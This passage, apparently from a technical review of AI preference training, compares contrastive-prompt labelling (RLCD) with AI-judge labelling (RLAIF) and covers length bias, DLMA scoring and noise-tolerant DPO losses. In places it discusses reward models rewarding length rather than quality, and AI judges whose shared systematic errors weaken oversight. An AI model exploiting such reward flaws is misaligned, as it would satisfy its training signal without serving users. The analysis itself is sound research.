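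Treating quality as a single number is another simplification. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on criteria including relevance, truthfulness and safety for 2,205 pairs of responses in *PRIMEAPE*, a benchmark for AI judges. In 10.2% of the pairs, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another, so no single ordering is correct. On safety, people called 94.6% of the pairs a tie. Most of the prompts were ordinary requests, where two normal responses rarely differ in harmfulness, so a judge forced to choose the safer one would mostly produce noise. Contrasting prompts could create a difference in safety, but they might also change relevance, and each aspect would then have its own Δ.

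The assumption of independent errors fails most clearly in Yang and colleagues' own results. Independent errors can lower a judge's accuracy to 50% but not below it, and the judge labels for harmlessness were only 44% and 46% accurate. The reward model trained on the 7-billion-parameter judge's labels agreed with people on only 35.6% of 2,000 pairs, compared with 52.4% for the one trained on prompt labels. Training had averaged out the independent errors and kept the systematic ones. Bai and colleagues had also found that a judge's harmlessness labels produced a reward model that beat chance only when the judge had worked examples in its prompt and well over 10 billion parameters.

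Larger judges have systematic errors too. Ten of the twelve judges that Mikhailov and colleagues tested favoured longer responses more often than people did. Most also favoured responses from their own model family, although this bias should matter little in RLAIF, where one model writes both responses. A judge may also share the generator's mistakes, which is a more relevant problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer themselves.

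Adding more judges may not remove such errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three of the four judge models matched people's grammar scores for a piece of writing less than 4% of the time, and the fourth matched them 19% of the time, while the reference figure for human raters was 50.4%. Such low agreement suggests that the judges' scores were consistently off, and averaging cannot correct an error that all the judges make.

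Prompt labels have systematic errors of their own when the two prompts are badly matched, as in the earlier example of numbered lists.

The least realistic assumption today is that the judge is no better than the model writing the responses. Li and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models in 2026, picked the right response in 92.5% of RewardBench pairs. It scored 93.1% on JudgeBench, a harder set in which one of the two answers is objectively wrong. To match a judge with 92.5% accuracy, prompt labels would need a gap of about 2.0, more than twice the original break-even point. Benchmark pairs usually have a clear answer, though, so a judge would probably do worse on two random responses from one model.

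Price is no longer much of an obstacle either. JEV, a service that returns a verdict without any text, could label 40,000 pairs for less than $2. It also scored 92.5% on RewardBench. It was weaker on verdicts that require reasoning, with only 78.6% on JudgeBench.

Judges still do poorly when the right answer is a matter of taste or depends on facts they cannot check. The best judge in Mikhailov and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched people's choices 68.8% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have scored 66.0%. Li and colleagues tested whether three judges could detect made-up claims in long responses without a source to check against. The judges were right only 53.5% to 56% of the time, but their average confidence was above 90%. Prompt labels might do better on this task, because a model prompted to insert a false claim doesn't have to find it afterwards.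 They would still depend on the model's ability to tell which claims are false.

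## What models trained on contrasting prompts achieved

Yang and colleagues tested whether more accurate labels lead to a better model on three tasks: replying acceptably in conversations that often contain offensive material, giving helpful answers, and turning a short premise into a story outline. They always trained LLaMA-7B, which is very weak by the standards of 2026, and generated the preference pairs with either LLaMA-7B or LLaMA-30B.

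Yang and colleagues compared the RLCD model with three others: LLaMA-7B without further training, an RLAIF model trained on response pairs that one model both wrote and judged, and a context distillation model trained on the responses to RLCD's positive prompts. For each comparison, human raters scored 200 pairs of responses, and GPT-4 picked the better response in 1,000 pairs. The human raters used a scale from 1 to 8, and the researchers converted the ratings so that the two models' scores add up to 9, which makes 4.5 a tie.

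### RLCD against RLAIF

| Measure | Model writing the pairs | GPT-4 preferred RLCD | Human score, RLCD to RLAIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | 84.8% | 5.62 to 3.38 |
| Helpfulness in the harmlessness task | LLaMA-7B | 71.0% | 4.64 to 4.36 |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-7B | 85.4% | 5.88 to 3.12 |
| Story outlines | LLaMA-7B | 78.5% | 5.97 to 3.03 |
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | 60.3% | 4.71 to 4.29 |
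| Helpfulness in the harmlessness task | LLaMA-30B | 55.3% | 4.50 to 4.50 |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | 47.8% | 4.51 to 4.49 |
| Story outlines | LLaMA-30B | 35.9% | 4.76 to 4.24 |

RLCD won on every measure when LLaMA-7B wrote the pairs, usually by a wide margin, but most of that lead disappeared with LLaMA-30B. The 47.8% for helpfulness in GPT-4's comparisons may be no different from an even split, since the standard error for 1,000 comparisons is about 1.6 percentage points, but the 35.9% for outlines is a clear loss.

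Human raters, unlike GPT-4, slightly preferred RLCD's outlines, giving them a score of 4.76. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2, that score would be just under two standard errors above a tie, so this lead may also be due to chance. GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on only 59% of the outline pairs that both had rated, the lowest agreement in any of the comparisons. In their conference slides, Yang and colleagues described the LLaMA-30B results as "still equal or better", which fits the human scores but not GPT-4's ratings of the outlines.

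GPT-4 and the human raters also disagreed about whether RLCD was more harmless than context distillation. With pairs from LLaMA-7B, GPT-4 judged RLCD's response more harmless in 69.7% of comparisons, but the human scores were nearly equal, at 4.51 to 4.49. To the human raters, imitating the good responses made LLaMA-7B about as harmless as learning from the contrast did. On helpfulness, GPT-4 and the human raters both preferred RLCD by a wide margin.

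RLCD's lead shrank partly because RLAIF improved with a better judge, but RLCD also seems to have done worse with the larger model's pairs. GPT-4 preferred RLCD's helpfulness responses to those of untrained LLaMA-7B in 90.7% of comparisons when LLaMA-7B had written the pairs, and in 81.3% when LLaMA-30B had. For outlines, the figure fell from 76.0% to 55.7%. Yang and colleagues also scored the responses with the separate reward model they had used to check the labels. On helpfulness, RLCD's average score fell from 0.98 to 0.80, while RLAIF's rose from 0.06 to 0.91.

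This is odd, because LLaMA-30B's prompt labels were more accurate. One possible reason is that the same prompts produced a larger gap with the larger model, which left too few close pairs in the data. Another is that the reward model learned from text unlike what LLaMA-7B would write, although the same was true for RLAIF, and its helpfulness still improved. Chance differences between training runs may also have contributed.

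### What the reward models had learned

The table adds the remaining results to the harmlessness figures already given for LLaMA-7B's pairs. It shows how often each reward model gave the higher score to the response people preferred, out of 2,000 pairs for each aspect.

| Aspect | Model writing the pairs | RLAIF | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-7B | 35.6% | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | LLaMA-30B | 45.7% | 55.9% |
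| Helpfulness | LLaMA-7B | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Helpfulness | LLaMA-30B | 66.2% | 66.7% |

RLCD's 52.4% is only about two standard errors above chance. Yang and colleagues suggest one source of the systematic error that put RLAIF below chance. A small model asked which response is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the more harmful one. In places, the judge's instructions also asked for helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

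A reward model that agreed with people barely more often than chance still produced a language model whose responses GPT-4 rated more harmless than those of untrained LLaMA-7B in 82.8% of comparisons. The RLAIF reward model agreed with people only 45.7% of the time, but it also made LLaMA-7B less harmful, raising the average score the separate reward model gave it from 0.26 to 0.98. Agreement with people on a fixed set of pairs is evidently a poor predictor of how a reward model will perform in training. A reward model may fail to rank two mildly unsatisfactory replies and still reliably give insults low scores, which could be enough to improve a model that often produces them. Yang and colleagues also point out that the human labels may contain errors.

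### Ruling out other explanations

RLCD differs from RLAIF in more than the source of its labels, so its lead could have other causes. For instance, when LLaMA-7B judged pairs of responses for RLAIF, the probabilities it assigned were mostly close to 50:50, which gave the reward model less to learn from than RLCD's definite labels. Yang and colleagues therefore rounded these probabilities to 1 or 0 and retrained the RLAIF model. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 85.3% of comparisons on harmlessness, 87.5% on helpfulness and 71.3% on outlines.

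The positive prompt might also have helped by producing better responses. To test this, Yang and colleagues generated both of RLAIF's responses from RLCD's positive prompt and let the judge choose between them. GPT-4 still preferred RLCD in 81.2% of comparisons on harmlessness, 89.9% on helpfulness and 81.0% on outlines, about as often as it did against ordinary RLAIF. Better responses did little for RLAIF when the judge could not tell which was better. The small judge could not make good use of contrasting responses either, since training on its labels for RLCD's pairs produced a much worse model than training on the prompt labels.

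Giving the judge worked examples made a difference only at the larger size. With examples, the reward model trained on LLaMA-7B's harmlessness labels matched human preferences on only 40.6% of pairs, and GPT-4 judged RLCD more harmless in 80.2% of comparisons. The reward model trained on LLaMA-30B's labels reached 57.0%, slightly above RLCD's 55.9%, and GPT-4 judged RLCD more harmless in only 42.1% of comparisons. But this RLAIF model was less useful, because it gave nearly the same apologetic reply to very different questions. GPT-4 judged RLCD more helpful in 56.9% of comparisons.

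Human labels narrowed the gap too. Yang and colleagues replaced 20% of each method's pairs from LLaMA-7B with human-labeled pairs. RLCD's share of GPT-4's preferences fell from 84.8% to 68.9% on harmlessness, and from 85.4% to 55.8% on helpfulness. In a data set of 40,000 pairs, that would take 8,000 human labels, which would cost at least $8,000 at Lambert's prices. A developer who can afford that many gets most of RLCD's advantage on helpfulness without changing how the other pairs are made. RLCD kept more of its advantage on harmlessness, perhaps because the human labels had to outweigh labels from a judge that was wrong more often than right.

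### Did RLCD mainly teach the model to write more?

None of these controls accounts for length. With pairs from LLaMA-7B, RLCD's helpfulness responses averaged 118 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with about 35 for RLAIF and 79 for the untrained model. RLCD's outlines were also more than twice as long as RLAIF's.

Yang and colleagues' main example shows why length matters. Asked what Thomas Edison invented, the RLAIF model replied only that he was an American inventor and businessman, which doesn't answer the question. The RLCD model wrote a long paragraph covering the phonograph, the light bulb and over a thousand other inventions. Most people would prefer the paragraph, but it wrongly credits Edison with the video camera. With pairs from LLaMA-30B, the RLCD model's answer to the same question went on to invite the reader to take a five-question quiz.

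The evaluation was unlikely to penalise such mistakes. Human raters were told to read carefully, but also that "you can just go with your initial reaction". A rater who goes with an initial reaction will notice that a response is thorough more easily than that one of its claims is false.

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) investigated response length using RLCD's helpfulness data. The preferred response was the longer one in 63.1% of the 40,000 pairs. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to run PPO on a LLaMA-7B model already trained on example answers. Average response length rose from 59 to 94 tokens. A panel of simulated annotators, built from OpenAI models, preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's in 63% of comparisons.

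Singhal and colleagues estimated how much of the improvement came from length by grouping responses into 20-token length ranges and comparing the two models within each range. The average reward rose by 0.94 overall but by only 0.25 among responses of similar length, so about 27% of the gain came from something other than length.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

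reward = 1 − |length / 120 − 1|

The reward formula depends only on a response's length. A response of 120 tokens gets the highest reward, 1, and one of 60 tokens gets 0.5. The model trained on this formula averaged 98 tokens per response, and the simulated annotators preferred it to the starting model in 64% of comparisons. A reward model trained on 40,000 prompt labels had done no better than a token counter.

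The annotators did not simply like long responses. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight responses from the starting model and kept the longest, the responses averaged 117 tokens but had a win rate of only 52%. Training on the length formula without a KL penalty produced responses averaging 163 tokens, with a win rate of 51%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty blocks easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, so the model has to add description instead. If so, length was a useful target because it led the model to write fuller answers.

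The reward model's preference for length was also hard to remove. Singhal and colleagues discarded training pairs until, for any given difference in length, the preferred response was the shorter one as often as the longer one. This eliminated the correlation between length and reward on two other data sets, but only reduced it from 0.67 to 0.62 on RLCD's data. The ideal score given earlier, log P₊ − log P₋, may explain this. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its parts, so if each helpful sentence is 20% more likely under the positive prompt than under the negative one, one helpful sentence scores 0.18 and five score 0.91. Balancing the lengths stops length alone from predicting which response is preferred, but a response with more helpful sentences still gets a higher score.

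Given these experiments, length probably explains much of RLCD's lead over RLAIF on helpfulness when LLaMA-7B generated the pairs. The experiments do not show how much of the lead came from length, because Singhal and colleagues trained no RLAIF model and started from a different version of LLaMA. The longer answers may have been more helpful, but a developer could have got longer answers without preference labels.

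Length explains the other results less well. In the harmlessness task, RLCD's responses averaged 67 tokens, almost the same as the untrained model's, and GPT-4 strongly preferred them. With pairs from LLaMA-30B, RLCD's responses were slightly shorter than RLAIF's and won 60.3% of the harmlessness comparisons. RLCD's outlines at that size averaged 139 tokens and RLAIF's averaged 89, but GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's. Singhal and colleagues trained a harmlessness reward model on human labels, and it slightly favoured short responses, which makes sense because declining to answer is often both short and harmless.

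### Stronger models and better judges

In *PopAlign*, Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models and with DPO instead of PPO. Yi-34B-Chat, a model already trained as an assistant, wrote the pairs and acted as RLAIF's judge, and the smaller Yi-6B-Chat learned from the pairs. The first two rows of the table show each model's win rate against the *PopAlign* model, which learned from several kinds of contrast. The other rows show scores on general tests of chat models.

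| Test | Before training | RLAIF | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 48.4 | 49.5 | 35.9 |
| Helpfulness | 36.0 | 34.5 | 47.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 11.8 | 11.7 | 16.9 |
| MT-Bench | 6.0 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Arena Hard | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.9 |

RLCD's score on AlpacaEval is good evidence that contrasting prompts can teach a model more than to write longer responses, because that test corrects for GPT-4's preference for length. But training on RLCD's pairs also made the model much less harmless than before, which is worrying. Wang and colleagues used a single contrast for both aspects, with one prompt asking for helpful and harmless responses and the other for unhelpful and harmful ones. A chat model with safety training may respond to the negative prompt by refusing, which is unhelpful but harmless. Labeling by prompt would then make the refusal the worse response, and the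 model would learn to refuse less. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the model becoming more helpful and less harmless at the same time.

Lin and colleagues ran RLAIF in two ways with their large judge, LLaMA-3.3-70B. The simple version followed the original RLAIF procedure. In the careful version, the judge reasoned before giving a verdict and saw each pair in both orders. They trained three models of 2 to 32 billion parameters on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, and GPT-4o compared each trained model with its starting point. RLCD beat simple RLAIF in all nine cases. Careful RLAIF beat RLCD in seven, tied in one and lost in one. For the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, the win rates were as follows:

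| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple RLAIF | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| RLCD | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Careful RLAIF | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Prompt labels with milder contrasts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The differences between RLCD and careful RLAIF are small, and some are no larger than the variation between training runs. Still, they show that RLCD's large advantage in 2023 depended on RLAIF using a bad judge. A developer who uses a capable judge carefully should not expect RLCD in its original form to do better than RLAIF.

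The last row of the table shows that prompt labels can still compete with a strong judge. In this version, the model wrote an ordinary response, then used it as a reference to write a better and a worse one. Training began with pairs of better and worse responses, then moved on to pairs comparing each with the ordinary response. All the labels came from the prompts, but the results matched or beat careful RLAIF on every task. This suggests that RLCD's main disadvantage against the 70-billion-parameter judge was that its data lacked harder pairs. Lin and colleagues did not test whether milder contrasts would also match the much stronger judges of 2026, or a judge that can catch factual errors made by the model writing the responses.

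## Finding and correcting the wrong labels that remain

A prompt label is wrong when the negative prompt produces the better response. With well-chosen prompts, this should happen in a minority of pairs, but a developer who never looks at the responses can't tell whether the prompts were well chosen.

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, nearly trained two models on preference labels that were mostly wrong. The models, with 8 and 30 billion parameters, were meant to reason and answer in Cantonese. An earlier round of fine-tuning had made them less likely to reason before answering, and the smaller model skipped the reasoning in 64.5% of its responses. To build preference pairs that would restore the reasoning, the team sampled four responses to each of 60,850 prompts, two with a plain system prompt and two with the same prompt plus a request for an extremely detailed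 and comprehensive response. They expected the request for detail to produce better answers, so they labelled those responses positive and the plain ones negative.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, scored every response before training. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the plain prompt's response scored higher on 54.2% of prompts and the detailed prompt's on 19.9%, with 25.9% tied. If ties count as half right, the prompt labels would have been correct 33% of the time, which corresponds to a gap Δ of about −0.6 in the noise model. The detailed prompt's responses also scored lower on the larger model.

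The cause may be that the detailed prompt apparently made the smaller model skip its reasoning more often, perhaps because it put the detail straight into the answer. On a scale of 1 to 5 for completeness of reasoning, where a response with no reasoning gets 1, the model averaged 3.0 with the plain prompt and only 1.7 with the detailed one. Training on the prompt labels would then have reinforced the fault that Cheng and colleagues wanted to correct.

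They chose pairs by measured scores instead. For each prompt, they ranked the four responses by a mixture of judge scores, reasoning language and length, then paired the best with the worst unless their scores were too close. This left 12,204 pairs for the smaller model, from about a fifth of the prompts. But the mixture favoured long answers, and the trained models began to ignore instructions to reply with a single letter.

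A developer can catch a failure like this one without scoring all four responses to 60,850 prompts. In a random sample of 200 pairs, an accuracy of 33% would typically vary by only about three percentage points, so a check of that size would have shown that most of the labels were wrong. Finding the individual wrong labels that a good pair of prompts still produces is harder.

### Relabelling with a judge

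The obvious remedy is to keep the contrasting responses and have a judge pick the better one. Yang and colleagues tried this with the judge and instructions they had used for RLAIF. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the model trained on prompt labels to the one trained on the judge's labels for the same pairs.

| Measure | LLaMA-7B wrote and judged | LLaMA-30B wrote and judged |
|---|---|---|
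| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness in the harmlessness task | 75.8% | 53.2% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

The small judge's labels were again much worse than the prompt labels. Relabelling with the larger judge made little difference to harmlessness or helpfulness but clearly improved the outlines.

The outline result helps to explain why RLCD lost to RLAIF on that task. GPT-4 preferred RLAIF's outlines to RLCD's in 64.1% of comparisons, and the relabelled version's in 63.6%. The relabelled version used RLCD's responses, so changing the labels was enough to produce a lead about as large as RLAIF's. The problem was therefore probably the prompt labels, not the contrasting responses. Some of those labels may have been wrong, or RLCD may have done worse because prompt labels treat every pair as certain, while a judge's probabilities can mark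 a pair as doubtful.

Yang and colleagues suggest mixing labels from the judge and the prompts, but did not test this. One simple way would be to keep only the pairs on which the two labels agree. If Δ is 0.95, prompt labels are right 75% of the time. If the judge's errors are also as large as the noise model assumes, the two labels would agree on 68% of pairs, and 89% of those shared labels would be correct. But the discarded pairs would mostly be close ones, and a reward model needs some of those.

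Developers with a good judge can also do without contrasting prompts. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-jp-4*, describe a recent example, a family of openly documented Japanese models. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the model in training, with no positive or negative instructions, and relied on chance to make the responses differ. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, is an open-weight model from OpenAI. It gave each response a score from 1 to 10 for helpfulness or, on safety prompts, from 1 to 5 for safety. Liu and colleagues paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one and then applied three filters:

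- The best response had to be good in its own right, with a score above 6 for helpfulness or above 3 for safety.
- The scores had to differ by at least 2 points for helpfulness or 1 point for safety.
- Neither final answer could be more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

This produced 154,561 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model. The first filter removes pairs in which both responses are poor, which RLCD keeps. The second removes the pairs that the judge is most likely to get wrong. The third limits the preference for length that affected RLCD's helpfulness data but does not eliminate it, because every pair would still pass this filter if the preferred answer were always 40% longer.

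A judge that scores responses one at a time also doesn't have to read two long responses together. Terms of use may restrict the choice of judge. Liu and colleagues ruled out OpenAI's proprietary models and Anthropic's Claude models because their terms limit the use of outputs for training competing models. A team under the same restrictions can't simply choose the most accurate judge, which makes methods that get better labels from the model it already has more useful.

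### Scoring a pair by its probabilities under both prompts

A model that is bad at judging responses in words may still contain useful information about them. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* introduced a method, DLMA, that extracts this information from the probabilities the model assigns. It generates a pair with contrasting prompts, as RLCD does, and then calculates how likely each response was under each prompt:

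R = log[π(a₁|p₊) / π(a₁|p₋)] − log[π(a₂|p₊) / π(a₂|p₋)]

a₁ is the response from the positive prompt p₊, a₂ is the response from the negative prompt p₋, and π is the model that generated them. Each logarithm is the ideal score log P₊ − log P₋ derived earlier for a reward model trained on unlimited prompt labels. DLMA computes the difference between two such scores without training a reward model.

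Two invented pairs show how the score works. The table gives natural logarithms of each response's probability.

| Pair | Response | Under p₊ | Under p₋ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a₁ | −42 | −50 | 8 |
| A | a₂ | −61 | −55 | −6 |
| B | a₁ | −40 | −39 | −1 |
| B | a₂ | −45 | −47 | 2 |

In pair A, each response is much more likely under the prompt that produced it, and R is 8 − (−6) = 14. In pair B, each response is slightly more likely under the other prompt. R is −1 − 2 = −3, so the label is doubtful.

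DLMA then adds the score to the DPO loss as a margin, the amount by which the trained model should come to favour a₁:

−log σ( β log[π_θ(a₁) / π₀(a₁)] − β log[π_θ(a₂) / π₀(a₂)] − β₁ clamp(R) )

Here π_θ is the model in training, β is 0.1 and β₁ is 0.2. The clamp limits R to between −40 and 40, because long responses could otherwise produce very large margins.

At the start of training, the first two terms are zero. For pair A the margin is 2.8, so the loss is 2.86 and the pair's weight in the update is σ(2.8), or 0.94. For pair B the margin is −0.6, the loss is 0.44 and the weight is 0.35. In ordinary DPO every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. Pairs with high scores therefore have the most influence on DLMA training. DLMA never reverses a label, even when R is negative, but a pair with an R of −40 starts with a weight of 0.0003 and has almost no effect.

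The next table compares how often this score and judges that answered in words agreed with GPT-4, and with human annotators, about which response was better. The model's own pairs came from contrasting prompts, and the other text came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set of human preferences about safety.

| Method | Own pairs: GPT-4 | Own pairs: people | Other text: GPT-4 | Other text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
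| Llama 2 7B, in words | 55.5% | 56.8% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Llama 2 70B, in words | 64.9% | 66.2% | 64.8% | 62.3% |
| Llama 2 7B, by probabilities | 77.4% | 79.4% | 53.8% | 51.0% |
| Llama 2 13B, by probabilities | 81.6% | 80.4% | 54.4% | 53.6% |

The 7-billion-parameter model judged its own pairs more accurately using probabilities than a model ten times its size did when answering in words, but its accuracy on other text was close to chance. According to the paper, a model's own responses are fairly consistent in style, so the main difference between them is the one the prompts created. Text from elsewhere varies in many other ways, which also affect the probabilities. A developer therefore can't use the score to judge text in general, and would have to compute it with whichever model wrote the pairs.

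Much of the 77.4% may come from the prompt labels themselves, because the score almost always agrees with them. Over pairs with one response from each prompt, the average of R equals the KL divergence of P₊ from P₋ plus the KL divergence of P₋ from P₊. Neither divergence can be negative, so R is positive on average whatever quality the prompts target. The table does not show how accurate the prompt labels are on their own.

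Two other results are better evidence that the score adds information. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4 preferred the positive prompt's response in 35% of pairs with a score between 0 and 10, and in 80% of pairs with a score above 30. GPT-4 may have called many of the remaining pairs ties, as it often did in the paper's other comparisons. The same trend appeared when both responses came from one ordinary prompt and the researchers used the contrasting prompts only for scoring. Those pairs have no prompt label, so the score must have reflected a difference in the text.

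But R measures how typical a response is of each prompt, which matches quality only if the prompts work as intended. If the positive prompt also encourages numbered lists, responses with lists will score higher. In the Cantonese case, the score would probably have confirmed most of the wrong labels, because responses to the detailed prompt would usually have been more likely under that prompt. DLMA can identify pairs that were mislabelled by chance, but it can't detect faulty prompts.

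The paper also measures what each part of DLMA contributes by comparing the full 7-billion-parameter model with versions that have one part removed or replaced. GPT-4 judged their responses to PKU-SafeRLHF prompts.

| Alternative | DLMA won | DLMA lost | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both responses from the same prompt | 53% | 24% | 23% |
| PPO in place of DPO | 42% | 15% | 43% |
| No score in the loss | 30% | 17% | 53% |
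| Untrained model given the positive prompt | 47% | 18% | 35% |
| DPO on human labels | 45% | 34% | 21% |
| PPO on human labels | 40% | 38% | 22% |

Contrasting prompts mattered most, and the score brought a smaller improvement. DLMA also outperformed the untrained model when that model was given the good prompt, which in theory context distillation cannot do.

DLMA won 43% of comparisons against RLCD on the same prompts and lost 25%. On helpfulness, it won 39% and lost 21%. These are clear leads, but the RLCD model was trained with PPO and DLMA with DPO. DLMA led the PPO version of itself by more than it led RLCD, so the training algorithm could account for the whole difference. The comparison in which only the score was missing is a fairer measure of the score's value, and DLMA led by 13 points there.

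### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

A developer can also keep the labels and change the loss so that wrong labels harm training less. Let z be the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which is positive when the model being trained agrees with the label, and let ℓ(z) = −log σ(z) be the usual loss. Suppose a fraction ε of the labels, chosen at random, are reversed.

The label-smoothed loss hedges between the two possible labels:

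(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z)

With ε at 0.2, the smoothed loss is lowest when σ(z) is 0.8, so training doesn't push the model above 80% confidence in any label. Smoothing reduces the harm from wrong labels, but the model also learns less from correct ones.

The unbiased loss is designed so that the errors cancel on average:

[(1 − ε) ℓ(z) − ε ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

For example, if the correct label for a pair would give z = 2, the ordinary loss with that label is 0.13. With ε at 0.2, the unbiased loss is −0.54 if the label is correct and 2.79 if it is reversed. The weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, is also 0.13. So with enough data, the total loss is what it would have been with clean labels. But the developer has to know ε, and the loss has no lower limit, so with limited data a model can keep reducing it by giving ever higher probability to the labels it was trained on, including the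 wrong ones.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid the need to know ε. They use losses for which ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) always equals the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + e^z), for which K is 1. The average loss under random flips is then

(1 − ε) ℓ(z) + ε ℓ(−z) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(z) + εK

Random label errors shrink the sigmoid loss and add a constant, but they don't change which model has the lowest loss, as long as ε is below one half. The sigmoid loss also limits the influence of a label that the model's predictions strongly contradict. At z = −5, the slope of the DPO loss is 0.99, close to its maximum, so the pair has a large effect on training. The slope of the sigmoid loss is 0.007, so the pair has almost none. This protects the model from wrong labels, but it also means the model learns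 little from correct labels that are hard to fit.

Nishimori and colleagues randomly reversed some of the labels in a set of 20,000 pairs, then trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters on the set. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's responses to reference responses on UltraFeedback, a widely used preference data set.

| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
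|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| Label-smoothed | 60.2% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 54.4% |
| Unbiased, given the true rate | 60.4% | 58.1% | 56.6% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |

The two older corrections did no better than plain DPO, even though the unbiased loss used the true flip rate. The sigmoid loss did better throughout, including on data with no added errors, which may mean that UltraFeedback already contained wrong labels. DPO's performance fell surprisingly little, by less than five points, when 40% of the labels were reversed, which would make sense if scattered errors mostly cancel out.

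A single ε gives every label the same chance of being wrong. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimate that chance for each pair during training. Let p = σ(z) be the current model's probability that the labelled response is better, and η the estimated share of correct labels. The probability that this label is correct is then

w = pη / [pη + (1 − p)(1 − η)]

The loss gives weight w to the label and 1 − w to its reverse. With η at 0.9, w is 0.9 when the model gives both responses an equal chance of being better. If the model gives the labelled response only a 10% chance, w falls to 0.5, and the label and its reverse have equal weight. At 2%, w is 0.16, so training mostly favours the reversed label. RE-PO keeps updating η towards the average of w. Using w = 1 − ε for every pair would give label smoothing.

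Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on two instruction-following models, measuring length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. On Mistral-7B, RE-PO scored 35.5%, compared with 28.5% for DPO, 29.7% for label smoothing and 28.1% for the unbiased loss. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, RE-PO scored 44.1%, compared with 40.8% for DPO, 41.3% for label smoothing and 37.3% for the unbiased loss. The size of the gain on Mistral depended on the starting value of η. Starting at 0.9 gave 35.5%, but every other value they tried gave about 31%, only about 2.5 points above DPO. Cao and colleagues also warn that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels.

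*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) also allows for ties, where neither response is better. During training, it compares each pair's z with a running average. A value well above the average suggests that the label is correct, one well below it suggests a flip, and one near it suggests a tie. The loss mixes the three cases accordingly. The term for a flip trains the model to prefer the other response, and the term for a tie discourages it from favouring either. The method starts with ordinary DPO and applies corrections only once the model has learned enough for z to be informative.

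Cho and colleagues compared several methods with DPO across 57 combinations of training data, model and benchmark, where 50% means no improvement over DPO. PLC-DPO averaged 60.5%, and the next best method 55.5%. RE-PO averaged 49.2%, so the gains that Cao and colleagues reported did not carry over to these models and settings. One reward model judged most of the comparisons. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of comparisons with DPO, and ROPO, an earlier method that includes a sigmoid-type loss, won 56.5%. PLC-DPO's lead over its competitors may therefore be smaller than the averages suggest.

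Comparing pairs with a running average also has a drawback, because some pairs will always fall below the average even if every label is correct. When Cho and colleagues reversed only 5% of the labels, the method still put 26.5% of its weight on flips. Some of that may reflect errors already in the data, but a method like this could also reverse correct labels in a clean data set.

### Whether errors in prompt labels look like random flips

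These experiments used data labelled by people or models, often with random flips added. Errors in prompt labels, by contrast, are most common when the two prompts happen to produce responses of similar quality, and rare when the responses differ greatly in quality. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that similar responses are more likely to be mislabelled and that their analysis does not cover this.

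The noise model gives an idea of how uneven the errors are. If the responses differ in quality by x, the label is wrong with probability 1 / (1 + e^(Δx)). With Δ = 1, about 24% of all labels are wrong, but the rate varies widely:

| Difference in quality | Chance that the label is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% |

A developer who set ε to 0.24 would trust the close pairs too much and the clear pairs too little. This is harmful with the unbiased loss. If labels for some kind of pair are correct with probability p, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence equals (p − ε) / (1 − 2ε). For a difference of 3, p is 0.95 and the formula gives 1.37. Confidence can't exceed 1, so training keeps widening the model's preference without limit. This happens whenever the difference exceeds about 1.15, as it does for roughly half of all pairs.

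Ordinary DPO needs no correction here, because these errors follow the Bradley–Terry model on which its loss is based. The symmetric losses don't need one either, at least with unlimited data. Nishimori and colleagues prove that these losses rank responses correctly whenever the better response is more likely to get the preferred label, which is true of every pair in the noise model, however close the two responses are. A tolerant loss might still help with a small data set, where the errors have less chance to cancel.

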